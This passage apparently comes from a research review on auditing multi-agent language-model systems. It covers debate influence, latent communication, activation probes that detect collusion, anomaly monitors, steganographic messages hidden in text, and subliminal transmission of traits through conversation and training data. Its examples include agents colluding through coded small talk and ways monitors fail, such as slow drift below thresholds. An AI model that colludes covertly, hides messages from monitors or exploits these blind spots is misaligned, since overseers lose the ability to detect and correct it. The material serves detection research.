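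An agent's response to an answer can depend heavily on whom the answer is attributed to. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied debates between copies of the same model and measured how often an agent switched to its peer's answer and how often it kept its own when the two disagreed. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen-32B switched 61 percentage points more often than it kept its own answer. Removing the labels that told the agent which answer was its own reduced the gap to 2 points. Since the agents were copies, neither answer should have had an advantage on average, and the labels seem to have caused nearly all of the gap.

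Gong and colleagues, by contrast, detected no difference when they described a teammate's message as unverified tool output or removed the attribution. Their samples were large enough to rule out more than a small difference only for some models, and only on one of the two question sets. The experiments also varied different things, and a model may respond differently to its own text without distinguishing a teammate's text from a tool's.

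### An audit of messages without words

Rerunning the receiver is especially useful in latent communication, where agents pass each other internal states instead of sentences, so there is no text to read. One such system, LatentMAS, copies the sender's key-value cache into the receiver. This cache holds numbers the model has stored about the text it has already processed. Receiving any cache at all might change the receiver's scores, so the higher scores that developers of such systems often cite may not show that useful thoughts are passing between agents.

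In July 2026, Zhang and Emu audited LatentMAS with two sizes of the Qwen3 model. They used four message settings: the real message, no message, a message the sender had produced for another problem, and one the receiver had produced itself. The five measures they calculated from these included positive signalling, positive listening and CIC. Positive signalling was whether the message revealed if the sender's own answer was correct. Positive listening was how much the receiver's predicted next words changed when the real message was removed, and CIC was how much they changed when it was replaced with the message from another problem. They measured both changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the CIC formula above when there are two equally likely messages.

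The other two measures concern accuracy. The content-attributable gain is the receiver's accuracy with the real message minus its accuracy with a message from another problem. The self-substitution gap is the receiver's accuracy with the real message minus its accuracy with its own message.

On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, messages lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Giving this model, Qwen3-4B, a message from another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and giving it the right content restored 5.17 of them. The larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the reverse pattern. On the competition problems in MATH-500, both effects were positive for both models.

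| Model and test | Net effect of messages (points) | Effect of another problem's message | Gain from the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's message beat one the receiver wrote itself by 10 points, but it was hardly better than a message about a different problem. A self-written message was therefore no better than none, and most of the benefit came from receiving any message from another agent. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did slightly better with its own message than with the sender's, though the difference could have been chance. Large changes in the receiver's predicted words also didn't reliably come with changes in accuracy.

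These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 100 GSM8K and 60 MATH-500 problems for the smaller model, and 60 and 40 for the larger. Zhang and Emu had set a margin of 1 point for calling an effect negligible, and none of their intervals for the two accuracy measures fell within it on either test.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) audited the same system with 500 problems and five runs per condition. On GSM8K, the right content added 1.52 points for Qwen3-4B and nothing for Qwen3-8B. The 90% interval for Qwen3-8B was about 1 point either way, well within the audit's margin of 2.8 points, the gain that the developers of LatentMAS had reported. The reversal that Zhang and Emu saw at 8B may therefore have been partly noise, although the two audits used different problems and settings.

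Cheng and colleagues also found a clear example of the problem with deletion. On a set of medical exam questions, replacing the sender's cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points. Replacing it with a cache from another question lowered the score by only 0.4 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about. An auditor who tried only zeros would have greatly overestimated how much the content influenced the receiver.

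The result changed when the receiver needed information that only the sender had. The researchers made up random pairs of names and words, showed them to the sender and asked the receiver multiple-choice questions about them. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the real cache, but only 23–25% with a cache of irrelevant pairs. With a cache from another example, it chose the answer that matched that example's pairs about 64% of the time.

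So the same channel can appear useless on one task and decisive on another. A negative result on problems the receiver can solve alone doesn't show that the channel is harmless. To look for hidden influence, an auditor should test decisions where the receiver lacks information or has no strong preference between the options. Other systems may transmit much less. In the same test of private facts, Cheng and colleagues found a content effect of only 7 to 11 points in a system called KVComm and detected none in another called C2C.

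### What changes a receiver's mind

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) applied a series of interventions to debates in ordinary text. They assembled 2,400 questions, 800 each on knowledge and reasoning, on values and moral judgement, and on safety, such as whether to comply with a harmful request. Of these, 1,700 had a reference answer. The other 700 had none, so a changed answer to one of these could show influence without counting as an improvement or a mistake.

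The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each debate, three copies of one model answered a question separately, then spent three rounds reading one another's responses and revising their own. In a control condition called reflection, the agents had the same number of rounds but saw only their own previous responses. Agents often change their answers when given another chance to think, so the effect of communication is the difference between debate and reflection.

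To find out when agents changed their minds, researchers made them answer right after reading the messages, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that changed their answers in debate, this forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Many receivers had settled on a new answer just by reading, so the arguments they wrote afterwards can't have caused the change.

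Two controls on Qwen tested whether the forced answer was a fair measure. Neutral filler inserted before the forced answer left the gap between debate and reflection roughly unchanged, at 47 points. Inserting the model's reasoning about a different question reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Batra and colleagues conclude that text which merely looks like reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But much of the narrowing came from a rise in the reflection figure, to 48.0%, and it isn't clear why unrelated reasoning should bring an agent closer to its eventual answer.

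The researchers then separated each peer's answer from its reasoning and measured how each changed the odds that the receiver would choose the peer's answer over its own previous one. On Qwen, showing only the answers multiplied these odds by about 1.8, showing only the reasoning by 3.7, and showing both by 7.0. On a logarithmic scale, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. The effect of showing both was close to that sum on Qwen, larger on Llama, and smaller on Gemma.

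The reasoning probably had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers removed only the line giving the final answer, and an argument usually makes clear which answer it supports. The result still suggests that auditing a population of agents by searching for shared conclusions could miss influence, since an agent could pass on an answer without stating it.

The same text also had a different effect depending on its stated author. Batra and colleagues swapped a peer's response with the receiver's own previous response, so that each appeared under the other's label. Labelling a text as the receiver's own roughly doubled the odds that Qwen would give that text's answer, tripled them for Llama and nearly quadrupled them for Gemma. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt changed the odds by about 3% at most.

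This bias is the opposite of the one Choi and colleagues found, where labels made agents favour their peers. The two studies used mostly different models, and Choi and colleagues let agents write full responses while Batra and colleagues forced an immediate choice. Either difference might explain the disagreement. An auditor can conclude that authorship matters, but has to measure the direction of the bias in the agents being audited.

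Describing a peer as having a strong record on similar questions, instead of a poor one, also multiplied the odds that the model chose the peer's answer, by 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. Describing the peer as a tenured professor instead of an ordinary member of the public had almost no effect on Qwen or Llama, but multiplied the odds by 2.2 on Gemma. In all three models, a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. If agents know one another's records, a rerun that removes the sender's name from a note could badly underestimate how much the note influenced its readers.

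The experiments used groups of three small models answering questions with fixed options. They show that such effects occur, but the sizes may be quite different for larger models or for agents working on long tasks.

### Following the message inside the receiver

Batra and colleagues also traced how a message reached the receiver's answer. Most language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words as they process later ones. They left a peer's message in place but blocked attention to it from later positions. They compared the result with that of replacing the message with neutral filler, which they treated as removing 100% of its influence.

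Masking the message in every attention layer removed 132% of its influence on Llama and 117% on Gemma. Batra and colleagues interpret figures above 100% as complete removal. On Qwen, masking removed only 80%. Qwen is a hybrid model, and only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 carry forward a running summary of the text, which a mask can't block. An auditor who traced influence only through attention would miss part of it in a hybrid model like this.

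The loss of context doesn't explain these results. Masking an equally long stretch of the receiver's own earlier response increased the peer's influence by 14% on Qwen and 20% on Gemma. Blocking the message only at the position where the model chose its answer removed less than half of the effect. Most of the influence had reached the answer indirectly, through the words between the message and the answer.

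Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, ran a receiver with a message and recorded some of its activations on the words that followed the message. They then removed the message or shuffled its words, ran the receiver again and restored the recorded activations. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, restoring the activations reproduced more than 96% of the answer changes that the message had caused in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B.

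Activations recorded with a different message reproduced 41% of the changes in Gemma and 55% in Qwen. Part of the effect was therefore specific to the message, but much of it may have come from reading any message. Relatively few messages changed whether an answer was correct. In Qwen3-4B, 5.7% corrected a mistake and 1.2% introduced one.

### From influence to shared errors

Batra and colleagues also compared the agents' majority answer after three rounds of debate with a vote on their first answers. They used questions that had a reference answer and fixed options, and to which every agent had given a readable response. Debate raised accuracy from 88.0% to 89.2% on Qwen and by a similar amount on Gemma. The gain on Llama was half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

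The agents also became less independent. If the correctness of three agents' answers has correlation $\rho$, their majority vote corrects errors about as well as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

independent voters. This equals 3 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left them equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. By then, 94–99% of the debating groups were unanimous, against about 36% of the groups that only reflected.

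The agents usually agreed on the answer that most of them had started with. When a three-round debate began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, the initial majority prevailed in 73–83% of cases. On Llama, it prevailed more often when the group ended up wrong than when it ended up right. A practice that two of three agents share could spread to the third in the same way, whether or not it is good.

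Debate made unanimous wrong answers more common in all three models. The rate rose from 6.6% under reflection to 9.8% under debate on Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% on Llama, and by 3.6 points on Gemma. The agents under reflection were copies of one model and had never read one another's responses, so the reflection rates also measure how often a common cause produces unanimous errors. About two thirds of the unanimous errors under debate on Qwen, and three fifths on Llama, would probably have occurred without any communication.

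## The case for reading the agents' activations

An auditor needs some reason to suspect a message before rerunning an agent without it. If agents can coordinate without saying so, the transcript may give no such reason. Cachin's bound implies that no reader can distinguish coded messages from innocent ones if the two follow the same distribution. But an agent that sends or acts on a hidden signal still has to compute something that an ordinary agent doesn't, and an auditor might find that difference in the model's activations.

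*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes a test that is hard to pass by reading the text alone. Four agents played blackjack and chatted at the table. In 20 games two were a card-counting team, and in another 20 everyone played independently. One member of the team tracked the cards and hinted through small talk at how promising the next hand looked, and the other bet accordingly. Each team invented its own code in private. In one team's code, a complaint about the weather meant the partner should sit out the next hand.

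When Qwen3-32B read the table talk, it caught one of the 20 card-counting teams, and only three after the researchers told it about card counting. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, caught 19 when told about the threat, but also flagged 9 of the 20 innocent games. It made no mistakes after seeing examples from other card-counting games, but caught only 11 teams when its only examples came from the committee votes that the researchers used to train their probes. The text therefore contained the signal, but finding it took a strong model and information about what to look for. The best activation method for each model separated card-counting games from innocent ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

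### Building a probe

The first step is to collect labelled episodes. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in 17 fields, in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients will get a liver. Two members have instructions to argue for the patient with the weaker case because a major donor favours that patient, and not to reveal this reason. The two plan in private, and then all four discuss the case for three rounds and vote. In a control version, all four have honest instructions. Some agents refused to collude, so the researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as planned and their messages showed coordination.

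To keep the probe from learning superficial differences, the researchers varied the names and wording and made some honest agents argue forcefully. They also gave all four agents the same prompt for the final vote. But the colluders' secret instructions were still earlier in their input, and Mohsin and Rahman found that such probes mostly detect those instructions.

The next step is to record activations. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and each layer computes 5,120 numbers for every token. The researchers used layers 26 to 30 because middle layers tend to represent meaning most clearly. They recorded the numbers at the last token of each agent's response, when the model has processed everything before it.

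They then rescaled each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fitted a logistic regression to separate colluders from honest agents. Its weights define a direction $d$ of length 1, and an agent with rescaled activations $z$ gets the score

$$s = z \cdot d = \sum_k z_k d_k$$

For example, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and activations of (2, 1) would give a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. This simple method worked better in new environments than a small neural network, with an average AUROC of 0.81 versus 0.56 on Qwen3-32B. As a check, the researchers trained another probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it did no better than chance.

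Finally, the auditor chooses a threshold and tests the probe in environments that differ from the training episodes. The researchers tested their probes on blackjack and six other kinds of task, including code review, stock picking and news writing, without retraining them for any of the new environments. They called the whole benchmark NARCBench.

### Combining scores across agents

A probe scores one agent at a time, but an auditor may not know how many members of a group are colluding. Suppose five agents score 2.1, 1.8, −0.9, −1.1 and −1.2. Their sum is only 0.7, because the three low scores nearly cancel the two high ones. If honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, five honest agents will exceed this sum 38% of the time.

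The first two agents have a combined score of 3.9. A pair the auditor named in advance would reach that score by chance only 0.3% of the time. But an auditor who looks for the highest-scoring pair is testing ten pairs, and the best of them will reach 3.9 in 2% to 3% of honest groups. To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.3%, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to about 4.8, and this pair would no longer trigger an alarm.

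In practice, honest scores may not follow a normal distribution, so the auditor should run the same search on honest episodes and set the threshold from the results. Mohsin and Rahman did this with a statistic that can compare groups of different sizes. For a suspected group $C$ and the remaining agents $R$, it is

$$S(C) = \frac{\bar{x}_C - \bar{x}_R}{\sqrt{1/|C| + 1/|R|}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is an average score and the vertical bars give the number of agents. In the example, it equals 3.30 for the top pair, 2.19 for the top agent alone and 2.36 for the top three. The best group of any size always consists of the highest scorers, so the auditor can sort the agents and check only four groups instead of all 30.

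In Mohsin and Rahman's main test, searching for a group of colluders caught 76% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while taking the highest individual score caught 86%. Finding one colluder is enough if they all stand out, so a group search should be more useful when several agents each have slightly raised scores. Mohsin and Rahman also found that thresholds no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate when the wording of the prompts changed.

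HELIOS, the framework behind NARCBench, treats the problem as a composite hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that no one colludes, and the alternative is that some unknown subgroup of at least two agents does. It is composite because it covers many possibilities: 26 subgroups for five agents, and more than a million for 20. One option is a generalised likelihood-ratio test, which uses the subgroup that best explains the data:

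$$\Lambda = \max_G \frac{p_G(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Here $p_G(x)$ is the likelihood of the data if subgroup $G$ colludes, and $p_0(x)$ is the likelihood if no one does. Unknown quantities, such as how much collusion raises a score, take the values that fit best. Another option is to average over the subgroups. No known test is best for every group size and signal strength, and the researchers doubt that one exists.

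They compared five methods. Two follow from the likelihood ratio under simplified assumptions. The first, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score. The second, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Both derivations assume the scores are independent, which is doubtful for agents that have read the same discussion. The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses the average and spread of the scores. Sorted Concatenation trains a classifier on all the agents' activations, ordered by score. Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

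Checking a group after every round creates more chances for a false alarm, so HELIOS includes a way to control this risk. The auditor converts each round's evidence into a number that would average at most 1 in an honest group, whatever happened earlier, and multiplies the numbers together. The probability that the product ever reaches 100 in an honest group is then at most 1%. If four rounds give 3, 4, 2 and 5, the product is 120, so the auditor raises an alarm. The researchers left testing this procedure for later work.

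### Results in new environments

On committee scenarios from fields absent from the probes' training data, at least one method reached an AUROC of 1.00 on every model. Results in the new environments varied much more by model and method. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

| Model | Six new kinds of task | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
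| Qwen3-32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56–0.72 (three kinds only) | 0.40–0.99 |

No method was best across all models and tasks. On Qwen3-32B, Activation Alignment scored perfectly on blackjack but no better than chance on the other tasks. On GPT-OSS-20B, it was the only method that worked well on blackjack, where the others scored between 0.40 and 0.77. An auditor could expect to do worse than the best scores, because an auditor has to choose a method before knowing which one will work.

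Performance was also weaker at a strict threshold. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusion in the six new kinds of task at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure is uncertain because there were only 36 control runs, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of 2.8%. In blackjack, however, Activation Alignment caught every colluding team without a false alarm.

Larger groups were harder to monitor. When two of eight Qwen3-32B agents colluded, Deception Split's AUROC on the six kinds of task was 0.58, compared with 0.88 when two of four agents colluded. The best of the other methods reached 0.64. Every method still scored above 0.99 on blackjack. Telling the agents they were being evaluated had a smaller effect, lowering Deception Split's average AUROC in the new environments from 0.89 to 0.82.

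### Collusion without instructions

In all these tests, the researchers had told agents to collude. They also tried the probes on collusion that arose without instructions. In one experiment, pairs of agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a bug stopped them from sending enough information to check it. The researchers judged that at least one agent had colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods were at chance.

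The agents' explanations mentioned collusion in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds. The agents may have coordinated without saying so, which is the situation activation probes are meant for. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just used poor judgement. If it was poor judgement, there may have been no hidden intention for a reader or a probe to find.

A second experiment gave agents a shared message board where they could find a request for help and post a solution. Only four agents posted one in 1,152 runs. The methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four positive cases are too few to support a conclusion. The researchers had also trained the probes on a different model and shortened its activations to fit. The same position in two models' activations can represent different things, so it isn't clear what these probes were measuring.

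Even a reliable collusion probe would not show who influenced whom. The researchers' strict definition of collusion requires that an agent would have acted differently without some message it received. They replaced it with a looser one, based on observed communication and harmful actions, because an auditor can't always test what would have happened without the message. In the example of the skipped check, a probe might show that A, B and C all intended to skip it, but not that B got the idea from A's note.

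### Departures from normal activity

Training a probe on collusion requires examples of collusion. AcMAS, which Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, introduced, instead looks for agents whose activations are unusual. It takes the final layer's activations at the last token of each response, scales them to length 1 and averages them over normal agents to get a prototype $\mu$. An agent with activations $h$ then has a divergence of

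$$\delta = 1 - \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} \cdot \mu$$

The divergence is small when the activations point in nearly the same direction as the prototype. Xu and colleagues flagged agents whose divergence exceeded 0.12, a threshold they chose using a separate set of examples.

In tests on agents attacked with misleading prompts, false tool results or false memories, AcMAS caught 92–95% of compromised agents on GPT-OSS-20B and wrongly flagged 4–7% of normal ones. A competing method that analysed the pattern of messages between agents wrongly flagged 20–26% of normal agents when agents acted in rounds, and 45–50% when each worked at its own pace. AcMAS did almost equally well in both cases because it doesn't depend on the order of messages. Its accuracy stayed above 97% in groups of 8 to 80 agents.

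The prototype needs only about 50 normal examples, but it works less well when the agents switch to a different kind of task. Xu and colleagues restored performance by adding 50 to 100 examples from the new task. For agents that act in rounds, they also updated the prototype after each round, giving 70% of the weight to the old prototype and 30% to the agents that AcMAS had just judged normal.

This updating could be a problem for an audit of norms. After ten rounds, the original prototype has less than 3% of the weight. If a habit changed the agents' activations slowly enough to stay below the threshold, AcMAS would gradually treat it as normal. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that gradually shift activations are an unsolved problem. A fixed prototype would avoid this, but might flag agents whose work had changed for harmless reasons.

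### Recovering a hidden message

Researchers can also use probes to try to recover the content of a hidden message. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trained models to take a secret from the prompt and hide it in ordinary-looking text. They recorded activations while the models wrote, then trained linear probes to predict the secret. They did the same with the original models, which also had secrets in their prompts but had not been trained to send them. Comparing the two helps distinguish signs that a model has read a secret from signs that it is preparing to send it.

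In the middle layers, the trained models and the originals usually looked alike. In the final layer, probes that relied on knowledge of the code recovered 95–100% of the hidden bits from most of the trained models, but only about 60% from the originals. Probes that didn't need to know the code also recovered more from the trained models in most cases. The difference often remained when the researchers changed the code so that no one could decode the secret from the text.

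This is evidence that one agent sends a signal, but not that another agent receives it. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) also found in *Now You (Still) See Me* that further training can remove the signal, but that a redesigned set of test prompts makes it detectable again.

### Who can read activations

These methods all require access to the model's internal computations. Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers have this access, as do developers that run their own closed models. Developers can also give it to outside evaluators before releasing a model. A company that uses a closed model through the developer's service normally can't see its activations.

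Monitoring takes little time for those with access to the activations. Xu and colleagues measured about 2.3 milliseconds to extract the activations for a response and less than 1 millisecond to calculate the divergence, or roughly 0.2% of the time the model took to write the response. An auditor may also be able to recompute activations from old logs by running the complete text that an agent read and wrote through the same model again. This doesn't require the agent to make any new choices, but default logs usually omit the text needed.

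Populations that mix several models are harder to audit. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, so Xu and colleagues would build a separate prototype for each model. If the agents come from several developers, each developer could score its own agents, but they would have to share those scores to detect a group that spans developers.

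## Whether influence shows in what agents write

A monitor that reads transcripts might look for borrowed arguments. If B justifies skipping the check with a point from A's note, B probably got the point from A. But an agent could change its mind without repeating what changed it, leaving a reader nothing to trace. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens, using comments from a real political campaign.

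### Ten comments and a chain of three agents

In 2025, campaigners in Taiwan tried to remove dozens of politicians from office through recall votes. Hsu and colleagues had language model agents judge 32 of these cases, covering 31 legislators and a mayor. Every agent read Wikipedia pages and posts from the politicians' official Facebook pages, then gave a stance from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly in favour), a confidence level and a short reason. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose training data ended before the votes.

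Three agents judged each case in turn, and the second and third also received the previous agent's stance, confidence and reason. In the main condition, the first agent read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of which favoured recall. The later agents never saw the comments or learned that they existed. The researchers also ran the same chains without comments to compare agents in the same position on the same case.

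The comments moved the first agent's stance by +0.171 on average, from −0.18 to −0.01. The shift was +0.105 in the second agent and +0.078 in the third, which was 54% less than in the first. Claude moved the most (+0.28) and Gemini the least (+0.07). Ten comments that mostly opposed recall moved the first agent by 0.066 in the other direction, which could have been chance. The later agents shifted less in response to these comments, but their shifts were significant when pooled.

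The influence faded because later agents partly returned to their own reading of the evidence. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the stance an agent received differed from the one its model had reached from the evidence alone. The agent moved away from the received stance in 42% of these handoffs. On average, receivers went about a quarter of the way back to their own judgement. They reproduced the received stance 76% of the time when the sender was a copy of the same model, and 53% of the time when it was a different model. A norm might therefore last longer among copies of one model, although the researchers detected no difference between single-model and mixed chains in the size of the later shifts.

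Most of the influence came from the written reason. When agents forwarded everything, the later agents' stances shifted +0.097 from their own evidence-only stances. The shift fell to +0.021 when agents forwarded the stance and confidence without the reason, and to +0.067 when they forwarded only the reason. These variants had no matching chains without comments, so the comparison is less strict than the main one. A reason can also reveal its author's opinion, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the argument from that of the wording. Still, it fits the debates Batra and colleagues studied, where a peer's reasoning also mattered more than its answer. A log that kept only agents' verdicts would omit the most influential part of their messages.

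### Looking for the comments in the reasons

To find out whether a reader could have spotted the influence, Hsu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare each reason with the ten comments. It counted only specific claims taken from a comment, excluding shared opinions and points the agent could have found in the official evidence. Only 14 of the first agents' 288 reasons (4.9%) restated a claim. The other 274 agents had still shifted by +0.147, so a search for borrowed claims would have missed nearly all of the influence. Like many receivers in the forced-answer experiments by Batra and colleagues, these agents may have settled on a stance first and then justified it, here with material from the official evidence.

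The reasons were slightly more negative in tone with the comments than without them. GPT-4.1 rated each reason from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and the average fell from −0.032 without the comments to −0.128 with them. Tone was more negative in 28 of the 32 cases (p = 0.0002), while length and certainty did not detectably change. The difference in tone, about 0.1 points, is too small to recognise in a single reason. Given how much it varied between cases, an auditor would need about 16 matched cases for an 80% chance of detecting it.

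This result supports the advocates of statistical tests, since a simple average picked up something that a reader would have missed. But the average was informative only because the researchers had also run the same agents on the same cases without the comments, which is the kind of control that advocates of reruns call for. In an ordinary log, a negative reason might just reflect an unpopular politician or a model that tends to write negatively. Similarly, a reader who sees a stance of −0.01 can't tell that it would have been −0.18 without the comments. Once an auditor has a control run, the change in stance is more direct evidence of influence than the change in tone.

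Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments worked through tone rather than argument. Their data don't establish this, because an agent that comes to favour removing a politician may then write about that politician more negatively. They do describe the change in tone as an association, not a validated detector. Extreme comments shifted stance about twice as much as mild ones, but they made the agents' reasons more negative only in Claude. A monitor tuned to tone might therefore fail on other models.

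### Associations that pass through conversation

Unlike the Threads comments, which were about the recall, the messages studied in *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had no apparent connection to the behaviour they changed. Language models have accidental associations. In a particular model, for example, a stated fondness for a certain number may raise the chance that the model names lions as its favourite animal. The researchers instructed the first of six agents to favour such a number and to spread the preference. The other five had ordinary instructions, and each agent passed a message to the next. They discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal (under 1%), then asked every agent for its favourite animal.

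Conversations about random numbers also changed the answers, sometimes a lot, so the researchers used ten random numbers as their control. Compared with this control, the associated numbers had a significant effect on the first three agents in 29 of 30 combinations of agent and animal. The effect weakened along the chain and was significant for six of the ten animals in the fourth agent, five in the fifth and three in the sixth.

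The researchers also tried numbers that made a model slightly more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions. With three agents, the average accuracy gap between the two kinds of number was 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third. Both gaps were statistically significant but far smaller than the effect of openly instructing the model to be misaligned, which lowered its accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%.

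A person reading these conversations would see agents praising a number and have no reason to think of lions. An auditor could reveal the connection with a message intervention, rerunning the third agent with a random number in place of the one it had read about and comparing its answers. However, the auditor would have to ask about animals. A rerun shows differences only in the behaviours that someone chose to measure, and an accidental association gives little hint of which to measure.

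Overt persuasion is easier to monitor than subliminal influence. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that spread when agents openly persuade one another, and reports that these ideas did not spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson considers subliminal associations much harder to filter or monitor. So far the evidence that these associations spread comes from an experiment where researchers started the spread deliberately, and it isn't clear how often it would begin by accident.

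### Influence through training data

In all these experiments, influence reached the receiver through its context, the text in its input at the time. Notes from an agent's memory also influence it through its context, and an auditor can delete them and run the agent again. Training instead changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so the influence remains even when the text that caused it is gone. Developers often train models on text written by other models, so one agent's habits can reach another through training.

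Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed any reference to owls, and trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Broadly harmful tendencies also passed through numbers. In these experiments, the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model or to be behaviourally matched, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

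One explanation is that an instruction to love owls slightly changes the probability of every number the teacher writes, through accidental connections in its weights. A student that starts from the same weights has the same connections, so learning to imitate the numbers also moves it towards the teacher's preference. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, which should create more accidental connections. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the explanation, although they tried only one version of the test.

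Number sequences are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues used ordinary sentences. They instructed each teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, to love one animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. Student models then trained on 10,000 paraphrases. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no such instruction. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the effect for owls could have been chance.

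The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animals. A student that learned from a dolphin-loving teacher's faithful paraphrases still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control, and the figure for eagles was 12.8 points. An auditor who read the training data would have seen hostility to dolphins and might have predicted the opposite result. A second model checked the paraphrases and found very few that softened the insults, but no human checked the meaning systematically, and small differences may have remained.

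A model that reads such data may show no sign of what it would learn from training on it. Hadley and Gultepe compared an untrained model's activations on number sequences from biased and ordinary teachers, and found nothing related to the animal. Cloud and colleagues had found that models couldn't identify the trait even with thousands of examples in their context. An auditor who removed the numbers from a model's context would probably see no change, and might wrongly clear the data for training.

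Hadley and Gultepe had some success with gradients, which describe how training would adjust a model to fit the data. The gradients pointed partly towards the right animal when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its activations, but not when they had biased it with an instruction. The researchers also knew which animals to look for, which an auditor usually wouldn't know.

### Ten generations of owl lovers

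Vo and colleagues asked how long such a trait lasts when each model is trained on the previous model's output. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had each write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set of sequences and had it write the numbers for the next copy. They repeated this until each of the three lines had ten generations of students.

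All three original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about animals, while the untrained model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The first generation of students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. This decline may not be typical, since the researchers chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter.

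The students' answers also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input. They had all trained with Qwen's default prompt, which describes the model as a helpful assistant. When the researchers removed it, the tenth-generation students didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers. But a probe gave positive scores on every question, averaging 26–29% of the teachers' level. In a control lineage with no owl-loving teacher, the score was essentially zero.

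The researchers then averaged the difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's, and added this average to the original model's activations while it wrote. With no system prompt, this made the original model mention owls in 18.9% of its answers. The same procedure with the control lineage produced no mentions of owls. So the students still had an internal difference that could cause the behaviour, although the behaviour did not show in their own answers.

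This favours the view that some evidence of influence exists only in activations. But the researchers built their probe from the owl-loving teachers in the other lineages. An auditor who didn't suspect owls could still compare a student's activations with the original model's, but would have to work out what the difference meant.

### Training a comparison model

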